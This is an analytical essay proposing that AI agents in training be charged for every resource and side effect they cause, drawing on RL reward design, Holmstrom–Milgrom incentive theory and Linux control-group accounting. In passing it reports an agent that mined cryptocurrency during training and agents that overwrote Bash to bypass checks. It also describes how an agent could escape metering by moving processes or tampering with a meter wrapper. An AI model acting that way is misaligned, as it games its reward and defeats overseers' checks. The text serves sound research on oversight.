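# Charging AI agents for everything they use and change: whole-environment metering

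## What agents are charged for now

Whole-environment metering is a proposed way to price the work of AI agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing commands or tool calls and reading the results. Most pricing schemes count a few items that are easy to measure, usually tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) and tool calls. Whole-environment metering would charge the agent for all the resources it uses and changes it makes on the machine it works on and, as far as anyone can measure them, for its effects beyond that machine. Nobody appears to have published a scheme that charges for all of these. The parts exist separately in operating-system accounting, agent infrastructure engineering, research on side effects, and incentive theory.

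An agent's commands run in a sandbox, which is an isolated container or virtual machine. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the working loop of coding agents such as Claude Code. The model reasons about the current state and emits a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. A surrounding program parses the request, runs it in a new process inside the sandbox, and returns the output to the model. Files, running processes and memory persist between calls, so each command works on what earlier ones left behind. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the starting state to the final score.

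A token counter measures the text a model generates, but not the work that text sets off in the sandbox. *AgentCgroup* treats text generation and sandbox work as separate sources of delay. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of agent models, calls everything outside the model's own text generation the "environment".

### How a score becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and shifts toward whatever scored well. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) uses a common version called group relative policy optimisation. The model makes a batch of attempts at the same task. The training code subtracts the batch's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the spread of the scores. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in above-average attempts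 more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The training code can do this without showing the model its score or a price list.

To make cost matter, the trainer puts it into the score. The usual objective is

reward = success − λ × bill

Success is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 otherwise. The bill is the total cost charged for the episode, calculated by multiplying each measured quantity by its price and adding the results. The constant λ (lambda) converts cost into units of success.

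Suppose λ is 0.5 per dollar and the model makes three attempts. The first solves the task for $0.40 and scores 0.80, the second solves it for $1.00 and scores 0.50, and the third fails after spending $0.10 and scores −0.05. The average is about 0.42, so training pushes the model strongly toward the first attempt, slightly toward the second, and away from the third. Adding twenty cents of unavoidable start-up cost to all three wouldn't change this, because the average would fall by the same amount as each score.

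Suppose the forty-cent attempt kept its bill low by running a heavy job in the background that no meter recorded. The attempt still ranks first, and training reinforces the background job along with everything else in it. Such a job is an unpriced channel, a way of getting work done or gaining resources that adds nothing to the bill. The gain doesn't have to serve the task. For example, an experimental agent called ROME began mining cryptocurrency during training.

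λ also fixes how much an extra dollar has to buy. At 0.5, another ten cents is worth spending only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, pick units that make this easy to read. They train a small controller to decide when a cheap model should consult an expensive one (neither language model changes), and they scale the consultation fee so that λ is roughly the price, in solved tasks, of consulting at every opportunity. Their default of 0.10 means that constant consultation must solve about one extra task in ten to pay for itself.

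They also note that maximising this reward is a relaxed version of a budget problem, in which the agent solves as many tasks as possible within a fixed average spend. The relaxed version replaces the spending limit with a constant price per unit, λ. Whoever sets λ therefore chooses the price and finds out only afterwards how much the agent spends.

Under plain subtraction, though, a success that cost more than $2 in the example above would score below a failure that cost nothing. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to step penalties and multiplies instead. Its reward is the value of the result times an efficiency factor between 0.5 and 1.5, with partial credit for failures kept small enough that no failure can outrank a success. The method is also meant to keep models from giving up tool calls. A 27-billion-parameter model, trained for comparison under a conventional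 efficiency reward, drifted partway through training toward making none at all. With either method, someone still has to decide what to charge the agent for.

### What training counts

Trainers mostly charge agents for only a few quantities, typically tokens, tool calls or steps. For models that only reason, without tools, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the typical reward as accuracy combined with a penalty on length. For agents, the penalty tends to fall on tool calls instead. *Translate-R1* (2026), a study of when models should use a translation tool, compares four cost mechanisms, the simplest of which subtracts a fixed λ from the reward for every tool call, regardless of outcome. This penalty is the same for languages where the model needs the tool as for those where it does not. *RetroAgent* (2026), which trains a model to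 plan chemical syntheses, reduces the reward for a successful episode for heavy use of a prediction model and for long synthesis routes. Ye and colleagues count tool calls and charge a repeated call twice.

These charges change agents' behaviour. In *Doing More with Less Tokens*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with a charge on the total input and output tokens over all turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, their smallest model initially solved 32.8% of issues and used 4.5 million tokens per task. Training on success alone raised the solve rate to 37.4% but also raised token use to 6.8 million. When training included the token charge, the model solved 40.0% of issues with 4.5 million tokens per task.

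They got this result by adding two conditions to the simple formula. The token term applies only when more than 60% of a batch's attempts succeed, and it can never turn a solved attempt into a discouraged one. The comparison is still good evidence that agents rewarded only for success can grow more wasteful as they improve, and that charging them for the waste can reverse this. However, the agents were charged only for tokens, and the published comparison covers only tokens and solve rates, so it gives no evidence that processor time or memory use also fell.

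Some trainers count elapsed time too. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* includes a reward that rises as the wall-clock time of an attempt falls relative to a reference time. Su and colleagues penalise both wall-clock time and money, which they calculate from input and output tokens at commercial providers' prices. A charge for time covers a slow test run whichever process it happens in. But the charge is the same for a job that saturates twenty processors for a minute as for a job that saturates one. Charging for time alone can even encourage the agent to spread its work over more processes. The MiniMax team wanted something close to this, and introduced the reward so that the model would learn to exploit parallelism.

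### What commercial invoices count

A company that runs agents typically pays for tokens and sandboxes, but most discussion is about tokens. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) notes that analysts usually analyze coding-agent cost by looking at input and output tokens, context size, cache use and model price. It argues that these quantities matter for billing but do not determine how much work an agent performs.

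Customers often pay for the sandbox capacity they reserve. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, charges $0.0504 an hour for each virtual processor and $0.0162 an hour for each gibibyte of memory, billed by the second. Its default sandbox has two processors and half a gibibyte of memory, so it costs about $0.109 an hour. The rate depends on what the sandbox has allocated, "not on how much it actually uses". An hour of compiling on both processors therefore costs the same as an hour of waiting for a model to reply, unless someone pauses the sandbox.

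The agents that Zheng and colleagues measured used on average 13.2% of one processor with one model and 7.6% with the other. An agent with similar usage in E2B's default sandbox would pay for two processors and use less than a tenth of that capacity. It could use the rest for anything at no extra charge.

Other vendors meter more closely. For its AgentCore Browser service, AWS charges for the processor time used, so idle waiting adds no processor charge, and for the peak memory reached so far in the session. Vercel charges $0.128 an hour for active processor time and $0.0212 per gigabyte-hour for memory, with separate charges for creating sandboxes, transferring data and storing snapshots. Vercel's charges cover a good part of what a whole-environment bill would include, but the company says its memory charge is based on the memory set aside, multiplied by running time, rather than the memory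 used.

### What a token bill leaves out

Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on 144 software tasks, 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash, and measured how long each part of the work took. The model's reasoning took 40–45% of elapsed time, starting the container and the agent took 31–48%, and running tools took 13–24%. Start-up and tools together took 55–60% of the time, which a token count does not measure.

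The headline share overstates how much an agent could learn from a better bill. Start-up time depended mainly on the size of the container image, which the agent does not choose, and a charge that is the same for every attempt at a task does not affect how the attempts compare. Excluding start-up, the tool time that a token bill misses and the agent can influence averaged 19.8% of the total with Haiku and 34.9% with GLM, and ranged from 0% to 86% on individual tasks.

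The number of tool calls is also a poor measure of memory use. Peak memory varied by a factor of 13.7 between calls to the command shell, depending on which command the agent ran. The number of conversation rounds had almost no correlation with peak memory (below 0.11). If every call had the same price, an agent could run a job that needs a gigabyte of memory in a single command and pay the same as for listing a directory.

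Sandbox use matters more when measured in money than in time, at least for cheap models. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran three models at their highest effort setting on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a collection of command-line tasks, excluding tasks that needed graphics processors. Sandbox processors and memory made up 16.4% of total cost for GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% for GPT-6 Luna, so a bill for tokens alone would have covered about a quarter of Luna's cost.

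Token prices probably explain much of that spread. The same paper lists Luna at a twentieth of GPT-6 Sol's price per token. It also reports that the price of the cheapest model able to solve half of an earlier version of the benchmark fell from $4.50 per million tokens among November 2025 releases to $0.111 among July 2026 releases, while the price of rented processor time stayed about the same. If that continues, a bill for tokens alone will cover less and less of the real expense.

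However, I would not read the shares as the fraction of cost that the agent doesn't notice, because the paper does not state the rates behind them. If they reflect reserved capacity, part of the sandbox cost builds up while the model is generating text, so an agent that wrote fewer tokens would reduce that part too.

### Three reasons to charge

E2B, AWS and Vercel charge to recover money, so their bills have to bring in enough revenue and be simple enough for customers to accept, but they can be wrong about particular runs. Vercel recently stopped billing for data that sandboxes download from the internet. That is reasonable for customers who install a lot of packages, but a trainer who charged agents by the new price list would teach them that downloads are free.

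Other systems count use in order to limit it. Microsoft's TokenOps adds up the cost of a run's tokens while the run is going, and can switch to a cheaper model near 80% of the budget, stop a run that has made too many calls, or halt everything at the cap. In 27 trials, average spending fell from $0.068 to $0.014 a run, and the number of runs that finished under the cap rose from 18 to 26.

In an early version, two agents shared a $2 budget but each kept its own count, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. The designers had picked the wrong charging unit, the entity to which use is charged, and they fixed the bug by keeping one ledger for the whole run. Pricing an agent but not the helpers it starts would be the same mistake.

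A cap affects an agent's behaviour only when its usage is near the limit. It does nothing to discourage an agent from wasting half its budget if the run still finishes under the limit.

The third purpose of charging is to shape what an agent learns in training, and whole-environment metering serves this purpose. Every unit counts, including the first, because the comparison between attempts picks up small differences. Omissions do more harm than they would on an invoice, where the vendor loses only a little revenue, because the agent may learn to use whatever the trainer forgot to charge for. Overcharging also does harm, through false penalties, which are charges for things the agent did not cause, could not avoid or was right to do. Some false penalties are hard to prevent when two runs of the same task can lead to different charges by chance.

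A whole-environment bill would contain these items:

- Tokens that the model reads and writes, and those of any other models it calls on.
- Tool calls and steps.
- Processor time, for every process the agent starts and every process those start in turn.
- Memory, by amount and by how long the processes hold it.
- Elapsed time from the start of the episode to the end.
- Changes left in the sandbox, such as new or deleted files, altered settings, installed packages and programs still running.
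- Network traffic in both directions.
- Effects on outside systems, such as messages sent, records altered and jobs started on other machines.

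## The case for charging for everything

Each item on that list takes work to measure, so the proposal needs an argument for including all of them. The argument has four steps:

1. When several attempts solve a task, training shifts the model toward the ones with the lowest bills.
2. A narrow bill, which covers only a few quantities such as tokens or tool calls, leaves out other ways of doing the same work.
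3. A model trained under a narrow bill therefore moves work to whatever the bill leaves out.
4. Charging for those things as well removes the advantage of moving the work.

Published experiments clearly show that charging agents during training changes what they learn to do. There is much less evidence on whether agents shift work to things they aren't charged for. The last step in the case for charging for everything depends on prices that a trainer can easily get wrong.

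### Three plans for one task

Suppose solving a task is worth 1, tokens cost 0.01 per thousand, and processor time costs 0.002 per minute, all in the same units. In plan A, the agent reasons through the problem at length. In plan B, it writes a short script and leaves it running in a background process to try every possibility. In plan C, it passes the hard part to a free outside service in 50 requests.

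| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Processor-minutes | 2 | 300 | 2 |
| Requests to the outside service | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Bill for tokens alone | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Bill for tokens and processor time | 0.404 | 0.68 | 0.084 |
| The same, plus 0.01 per network request | 0.404 | 0.68 | 0.584 |
| The same, if plan A needs 60 package downloads | 1.004 | 0.68 | 0.584 |

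If we charge only for tokens, B and C each score 0.92 and A scores 0.60. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +0.7 for B and C and −1.4 for A. Training therefore steers the model toward B and C and away from A, even though all three attempts solved the task.

Charging for processor time makes B the most expensive plan if the price is above about 0.0011 per minute. B uses 32,000 fewer tokens than A, which saves 0.32, but it uses 298 more minutes of processor time. At a lower price per minute, B would still cost less than A. C hardly uses the processor and is now by far the cheapest plan.

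A price of 0.01 per network request stops C from being the cheapest plan, as long as A makes no requests. But if A has to download 60 software packages, its bill rises to 1.004, which is more than success is worth. An agent that knew only plan A would do better to give up at once and score 0. C also becomes the cheapest plan again. A price above about 0.012 per request would make B cheaper than C, but no price per request can make A cheaper than C, because A makes 60 requests and C makes 50. To favour A, the trainer would have to charge one price for downloading a package and another for handing work to someone else.

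### Why small savings matter

Fang and Sun work out what happens when every attempt in a batch succeeds. Their method, described by Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, trains models to call a Python tool less often. If all the attempts succeed, the success term is the same for each and disappears when the training code subtracts the average. The push on each attempt is then approximately

(its cost term − the average cost term) ÷ the spread of the cost terms

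Only cost is left for training to respond to. The constant λ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so it cancels out, and prices a hundred times lower would produce the same pushes for the three plans. Fang and Sun treat this as a fault because slight differences in tool use can produce large pushes against correct attempts. Under a narrow bill, a low token price gives little protection, because once the model solves a task reliably, even a tiny saving from an unpriced channel can produce a strong push.

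*ASTRA* (2026), a project that builds training environments for agents, shows how directly behaviour follows the reward. It trained the same model with three rewards and kept everything else the same. When the reward was the share of sub-tasks solved, the agent made more and more tool calls until training collapsed. When the reward was the number of sub-tasks solved per tool call, the number of turns dropped sharply. A reward that combined the two kept training stable.

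However, training can only reinforce what some attempt does. If no attempt starts a background job, training can't reinforce starting one, no matter how many tokens it would save. A more capable model is probably more likely to happen to start one, so a narrow bill that worked for one model may not work for its successor.

### When one resource can replace another

An agent can shift work from one thing to another only if it can use more of the second to use less of the first. Economists call such things substitutes. If using less of one also reduces use of the other, they are complements, and a charge on the first reduces use of both.

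Tokens and tool calls look like substitutes in some settings. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) identifies agents that think briefly and call tools often, and others that think longer and make fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeed. This correlation doesn't show whether changing a price would turn one kind of agent into the other.

In other settings, making fewer tool calls also reduces token use. Ye and colleagues point out that the result of a tool call stays in the text that the model reads on every later turn. One unnecessary search therefore adds to the token count for the rest of the episode.

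Agents also waste a lot, and they can cut that waste without moving any work elsewhere. Ye and colleagues used a judge model to inspect 221 attempts at GAIA, a set of research questions that need tools, and found that 68% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. An agent like that can lower its bill for some time before it needs to move work. An experiment that stops early might therefore find only savings, even if longer training would have led the agent to move work elsewhere.

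### Did the work move?

Fang and Sun's experiment comes closest to showing that it did. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to solve maths problems, allowing at most four Python calls per problem. The charge rose with the number of calls and applied only to correct attempts on problems that more than a fifth of the batch had solved. They compared these models with others trained without the charge.

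On grade-school problems, the larger model's average number of calls fell from 0.83 to 0.02, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. Across all the maths tests and both model sizes, calls fell by 22% to 98% and accuracy changed by between −2.4 and +3.3 percentage points.

When the experimenters then switched the tool off, the model trained with the charge beat the other by 4.8 points on AIME 2024, so it had become better at working without Python. Work that it used to give to a tool had moved into its own text, which carried no charge. Fang and Sun wanted this shift, but their comparison tables list accuracy and calls without token totals, so they don't show whether it saved anything overall.

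The same method had much less effect on questions that need a web search, where calls fell only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question. Fang and Sun suggest this is because the models had not finished training and because reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks.

When Ye and colleagues charged for calls, token use fell too, rather than rising to compensate. They based the charge on how the number of calls compared with an estimate, fixed before training, of how many each task needs. At the more economical setting, their 9-billion-parameter model made 3.42 calls per GAIA question, down from 8.26, with almost the same success rate. The text it generated fell from 1,910 tokens per question to 1,040, and the total text it processed fell from 104,400 tokens to 34,600.

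Much of that saving came from stopping useless repetition, which leaves no work to shift elsewhere. Attempts that hit the 20-call limit accounted for 58.5% of the reduction, and almost all of them had ended in wrong answers.

The token figures don't measure the work done in the sandbox, though. Two of the model's four tools, Python and file reading, ran there, but Ye and colleagues don't report how much processor time these tools used. They also count splitting one operation into several calls as waste. An agent can make fewer calls by putting more code into each one, without necessarily reducing the work done in the sandbox.

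Experiments on token charges provide even less evidence about displacement. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes a penalty on words such as "wait" and "hmm" while a small model generates its answer, with no retraining. Responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter with little loss of accuracy. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a similar penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Length fell by 9.2% on average over five benchmarks, and accuracy rose from 48.5% to 50.7%. Models usually answer such test questions without a sandbox, so the results are evidence of wasted tokens but little evidence of where an agent would move its work.

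Neither these experiments nor Li and colleagues' results for coding agents directly test whether work moves into unpriced parts of the sandbox. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same coding tasks, with and without a token charge, and record processor time, memory and network traffic in both runs. If the charged model used more processor time per solved task, that would be good evidence that work had moved. A third run that also charged for processor time would show whether the extra charge reversed the move or shifted the work to another unpriced resource.

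### Did success fall?

Charging sometimes made the models less accurate. Ye and colleagues also tested them on four sets of questions that mostly need only two pieces of information, where there was less waste to cut. The 9-billion-parameter model did worse on all four, and on one of them its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at the economical setting. Even on GAIA, according to the judge model, 21% of the calls removed at this setting were necessary. Under the same scheme, however, the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on GAIA rose from 51.3% to 57.4% while its calls fell by half.

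The effect of a charge depends on how it is designed. Fang and Sun tried a simpler version of their method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding the cost term directly to the reward. Calls on AIME 2025 fell from 0.97 to 0.27 per problem, and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. With their full method, calls fell only to 0.70 and accuracy stayed at 26.7%. The competition has 30 problems, so the drop in accuracy is a difference of two answers, which is weak evidence on its own. But the simpler version also became unstable and collapsed later in training.

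*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also warns that strong penalties early in training can discourage a model from trying tools at all, so it never learns when they help. In an extreme case, the comparison model that Ye and colleagues trained stopped calling tools, and its success rate in training also fell when they trained it for longer. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once a length penalty makes answers shorter than the model needs.

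These failures weaken the case for adding more charges. If a single charge can teach a model to stop using its tools, adding more creates more ways for the metering to fail.

### Paying for one task out of several

Economists have studied a similar problem in wages. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills, so teachers may spend less time on creative thinking or on helping students express themselves.

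In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks at a private cost C, and the employer receives a benefit B. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. With two tasks, the employer has a noisy measure of task 1 and no measure of task 2. If the worker still puts some effort into both, the best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

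B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise.

The important term is C₁₂. If it is positive, effort on one task makes the other harder, and the employer should pay less for task 1 to protect task 2. If it is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier, and the employer should pay more. For an agent, task 1 might be saving tokens and task 2 might be saving processor time. If the agent can replace tokens with processor time, the right reward for saving tokens is lower than the tokens are worth.

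Their general formula also implies that an employer who can measure every task without error should pay for each at its full value, however strongly the tasks compete. This is the best formal argument for whole-environment metering. A trainer who measures every resource accurately can charge the true cost of each without adjusting for substitution, but if one resource can't be measured, the trainer may have to change the price of every resource that can replace it.

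Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a case where the best rate is zero. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure the builder's care, and a job done without care is worthless. The builder finds attention to speed and attention to care equally tiring, and will do some work for a flat wage. Any bonus for finishing early then draws all the builder's attention to speed, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

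The comparison with AI agents fails when the builder is paid a flat wage. The builder still works carefully without a bonus because the model assumes that people are willing to do some work anyway. A language model rewarded only for success may have no such tendency to spare resources, and Li and colleagues' coding agent grew more wasteful after that kind of training. Dropping the token charge would remove the agent's reason to move work into the background, but it wouldn't make the agent economical.

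### Objectives that leave things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that keeps optimising an incomplete objective. A person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but physical limits prevent the machine from increasing all of them forever. The machine's objective covers only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.

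The paper first proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could trade a little of it for a little more of something in its objective, so it would not have settled.

That alone doesn't show that the person is worse off, because the gains might be worth the losses. The paper's second theorem gives conditions under which the losses outweigh the gains. Roughly, any state of the world that is far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The machine then eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. Diminishing returns can produce the first condition, because each extra unit of what the machine pursues is worth less while the machine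 keeps taking from things it ignores.

For an agent in a sandbox, the attributes might be unspent tokens, idle processor time, free memory, intact files and the goodwill of outside services. Three of the model's assumptions need checking before we apply the result to such an agent.

The first assumption is that the agent can always trade a little of one attribute for a little of another. But in real tasks, an agent may have only a few workable plans, and at some point no amount of processor time will save another token.

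The model also lets optimisation run without end, while trainers stop after a fixed number of steps. Trainers can also look at what the agent is doing and stop sooner.

Finally, the case for charging for everything requires that an omitted attribute can fall a long way. A sandbox with two processors and a one-hour limit can't use more than 120 processor-minutes, which would cost 0.24 at the prices in the example, so Plan B would exceed the sandbox's capacity. Such limits cap the harm from unpriced resources inside the sandbox. They don't cap the harm to other people's systems in the same way, because a single request can delete a database.

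### Does a longer bill help if it is still incomplete?

A whole-environment bill would still leave something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with legal contracts and argues that complete specification is routinely impossible, because some outcomes are too hard to foresee or describe and engineers cannot build others into a reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem applies to any incomplete objective, including one that prices nine attributes out of ten. A single omission is enough for the result to hold if the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

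Charging for one more attribute can't make the final state worse if limits keep the losses finite, the prices are right, and the value of each attribute doesn't depend on the others. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, the machine ends in the best state it can reach with every omitted attribute at its minimum. When an attribute is added to the objective, it no longer has to be at its minimum, while the other omitted attributes stay at theirs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't say that adding an attribute can't make things worse, but it follows from their result.

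But that conclusion applies to the end of the process, when the agent is already exploiting everything it can. Earlier on, charging for more things can do harm. In the three-plan example, B and C are charged the same when the bill covers only tokens. Adding a charge for processor time makes C the clear winner. If the outside service that C uses belongs to a volunteer who pays for every request, the new charge teaches the agent to save the trainer's processor time by wasting the volunteer's money.

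When one price is wrong, correcting another can make things worse. Economists call this the problem of the second best, and Holmstrom and Milgrom place their results in this tradition. The usual remedy is to adjust all the prices together, including prices that would need no correction on their own.

The order in which a trainer adds items therefore matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest starting with the attributes that the person currently cares about most, relative to how much of the physical limit each uses up. They prove that an objective built this way leaves the person better off for small changes from the starting point, as long as the machine doesn't destroy resources for no gain. The person then has to revise the objective as conditions change. This gives agent trainers a reason to start charging early for deleted files or messages to strangers, even though tokens are easier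 to count.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that leaves unchanged every attribute its objective omits. Gains on the objective are then real gains, because the machine can't sacrifice anything else to get them. If the person also keeps revising the objective, the process converges on the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it would be hard to make a machine avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. An agent also can't do much work without affecting the processor, the files or the network.

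### Charging less instead

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result suggests an easier remedy than measuring everything. If some tasks are hard to measure, the employer can weaken the rewards for the others. A trainer could likewise charge the agent less for tokens, until moving work into the background is no longer worthwhile.

Lowering λ isn't enough under group relative policy optimisation, because it weakens the charge only when some attempts in a batch fail. The difference between success and failure then dominates the scores. When every attempt succeeds, λ cancels out, and the push toward the attempt with the lowest charge is as strong as before. The charge would therefore have its full effect on easy tasks and the least effect on hard ones.

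Trainers have found other ways to soften the push from cost. Fang and Sun calculate the pushes from success and cost separately, then cap the one from cost at slightly less than the size of the one from success, plus a small constant. If every attempt succeeds, the push from success is zero and the cap is just the constant, so cost has a limited effect. This is why their full method removed fewer calls than the simpler version.

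*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) charges for tool calls only beyond a budget based on a known correct solution, so an agent that stays within the budget gains nothing by hiding a call. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes charges on length that vary with the model's accuracy, and others that apply only when they are unlikely to reduce it.

Weaker charges leave more waste in place, so the choice depends on what the trainer wants to prevent. If the resources the agent isn't charged for cost little and the sandbox has firm limits, a modest token charge may be good enough. If the agent can affect systems that other people rely on, even a weak incentive to use those systems could do a lot of harm.

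Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss forbidding an activity. An office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a rule that limits them to 2% of working hours. They find that employers should restrict outside activities most when the main job is hard to measure and reward. A sandbox that stopped background processes and blocked the outside service would leave only plan A, and the trainer wouldn't need to set a price for either. But a ban would also prevent the agent from using a background process on tasks where that was the best way to do the work.

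## Charging for processes, memory and time

To charge by the processor-minute, the trainer first has to decide which minutes to count. An agent's test command may start a compiler, which starts eight helper processes, while the operating system also uses processor time to deliver the files they need. A meter that covered only the process the agent started would miss most of that processor time.

### Why a process is often the wrong unit

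People who ran web servers had the same problem in the 1990s. In *Resource containers* (1999), Banga, Druschel and Mogul traced it to the two jobs that operating systems give to a process, which is a running program with its own memory. A process is a unit of protection, because other programs can't reach into its memory, and most systems also charge resource use to it. They argued that an activity often doesn't correspond to a single process.

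A web server may pass a request to a separate program, which splits the request's resource use between two processes. It may also handle thousands of visitors in a single process, leaving the system with no record of which visitor used the processor time. Work done by the kernel, the core of the operating system, is even harder to assign. When data arrives from the network, the kernel interrupts whatever is running to deal with it. Most systems at the time charged that work to the "unlucky process" that was running, or to no process at all.

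Charging usage to threads, the separate strands of work within a process, doesn't solve this. A request may need several threads in different processes, and a thread may switch back and forth between requests.

Their remedy was the resource container, an account separate from any process. The program ties each thread to a container, and the kernel charges that container for whatever the thread uses. A new thread starts with its creator's container, and the program can switch a thread to another container when the thread moves on to another request. Network connections have containers too, so the kernel can charge incoming data to the right one. Containers can be nested, and a parent's limits apply to its children. Some mainframe systems already treated all of a user's processes as one account, but they couldn't split one process's work between accounts.

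Banga and colleagues built this into a version of Unix and tested it on a web server that delivered small files. Some visitors requested pages generated by separate programs, which used about two seconds of processor time per page. On the unmodified system, four such requests at once left the server with 40% of the processor and cut its file deliveries to 44% of the maximum. They then put all the page-generating programs in one container and capped it at 30% of the processor, and later at 10%. The system enforced both caps almost exactly, and file deliveries stayed almost constant as the number of page requests rose from one to five. Creating a new container for every request had no noticeable effect on the server's speed.

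These are good results for accounting, but the experiments tested limits and priorities rather than prices. The server's programmers also had good reason to keep the accounts accurate, while an agent trained under a charge gains from being undercharged. In the 1999 design, a process can move its threads to a different container at any time, or detach a container from its parent. Banga and colleagues said that a practical version would need access controls, but had no space to discuss them. An agent with those powers could avoid being charged for its work, so a trainer needs a grouping that the agent can't change.

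### What Linux counts

A Linux control group counts and limits the resources used by a group of processes and their descendants. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's official documentation, sets out the rules.

Every process belongs to exactly one control group, and the groups form a tree. A new process starts in its parent's current group. If the trainer puts the agent's command shell in a group before the episode begins, everything the shell starts will join that group. This includes background jobs like the one in plan B of the earlier example, even if the trainer doesn't know they exist.

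| Resource | What the kernel reports for a group | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Total time, including kernel work for the group's processes | The speed at which the processor ran |
| Memory | Current and peak use, including programs' data, cached files, some kernel records and TCP network buffers | The total held over time |
| Disk | Bytes and operations, read and written, for each device | Space occupied, and data not yet written |
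| Processes | Current and peak number | How many started and finished |
| Network | Only the memory in TCP buffers | Bytes sent and received |

The processor total is always available, but the memory and disk counts are off by default in Linux, so the trainer has to switch them on. Heo describes memory tracking as "not completely water-tight", and the total leaves out memory reserved in unusually large blocks unless the administrator includes it. There is a count for memory on devices such as graphics cards, but none for the time a graphics processor spends working.

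None of the documented controllers counts network traffic. An agent could download ten gigabytes, process the data as it arrived and discard it, and the group's memory figure would include only the small part waiting in buffers. The trainer needs a separate counter, either at the sandbox's network connection or in a small program loaded into the kernel. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. The platform already loads such a program for each sandbox, although the program's purpose is to block forbidden traffic. One installation runs about 3 million sandboxes a day.

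### When a process exits or moves

The count of processor time is a running total, so it still includes processes that have finished. The kernel charges an area of memory to the group that created it, but only until that memory is released. The kernel frees a program's own data when the program exits, but files that the program read may stay in the cache and still be charged to the group. Current memory use can therefore stay high after every command has finished.

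The trainer also has to choose when to read the counters. The controller that Zheng and colleagues built gives each shell command its own child group, records the peak memory and duration, and removes the group when the command exits. This allows each command to be charged separately without changing the agent's software. But a command that starts a background job returns at once while the job keeps running. A reading taken then would miss everything the job used afterwards, and Linux can't remove a group that still contains a live process.

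The parent group's total includes the later use, so the trainer should base the charge on that total and keep the child groups for diagnosis. The trainer should keep counting until the kernel reports that the group has no live processes. It can also end the episode with a single instruction that kills the whole group, including any processes that start during the kill.

When a process moves to another group, the new group is charged for the processor time the process uses from then on. The memory it already holds stays charged to the old group, as do any child processes it started earlier. An agent that could move its processes out of the sandbox's group would avoid most of the charges.

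Linux lets ordinary users move a process from one group to another only if they have write access to a group above both. But many agents run their commands as root, the all-powerful administrator account, as in the sample session in Huang and colleagues. A trainer who allows this needs another barrier. Linux can limit the sandbox's view to part of the tree of groups and, with the right setting, reject any move into or out of that part.

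The agent should also be unable to alter the meter. Zheng and colleagues collect their itemised figures with a wrapper around Bash, the program that runs shell commands. On DSec, agents looking for answers to their tasks tried to overwrite Bash to bypass checks or insert commands into later sessions. An agent that overwrote a metering wrapper could falsify the itemised figures, but the total for the whole group would still be correct if the trainer read it from outside.

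### Shared memory and delayed writes

When processes in several groups use the same area of memory, Linux charges only one group. Heo says nobody can predict which group that will be, although over time the charge tends to settle on one with enough room under its memory limit. So two agents that use the same cached library in the same way could receive different bills.

Disk writes have a different problem, because Linux usually delays them. Suppose a command writes a one-gigabyte file:

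1. The kernel puts the data in memory and marks it as modified. The group's memory use rises by a gigabyte, but its disk count doesn't change.
2. The kernel assigns the file to a control group for the purpose of charging disk writes.
3. Some time later, the kernel copies the data to disk and adds the bytes to that group's count.
4. If another group becomes responsible for most of the file's modified data, the kernel reassigns the file to that group.

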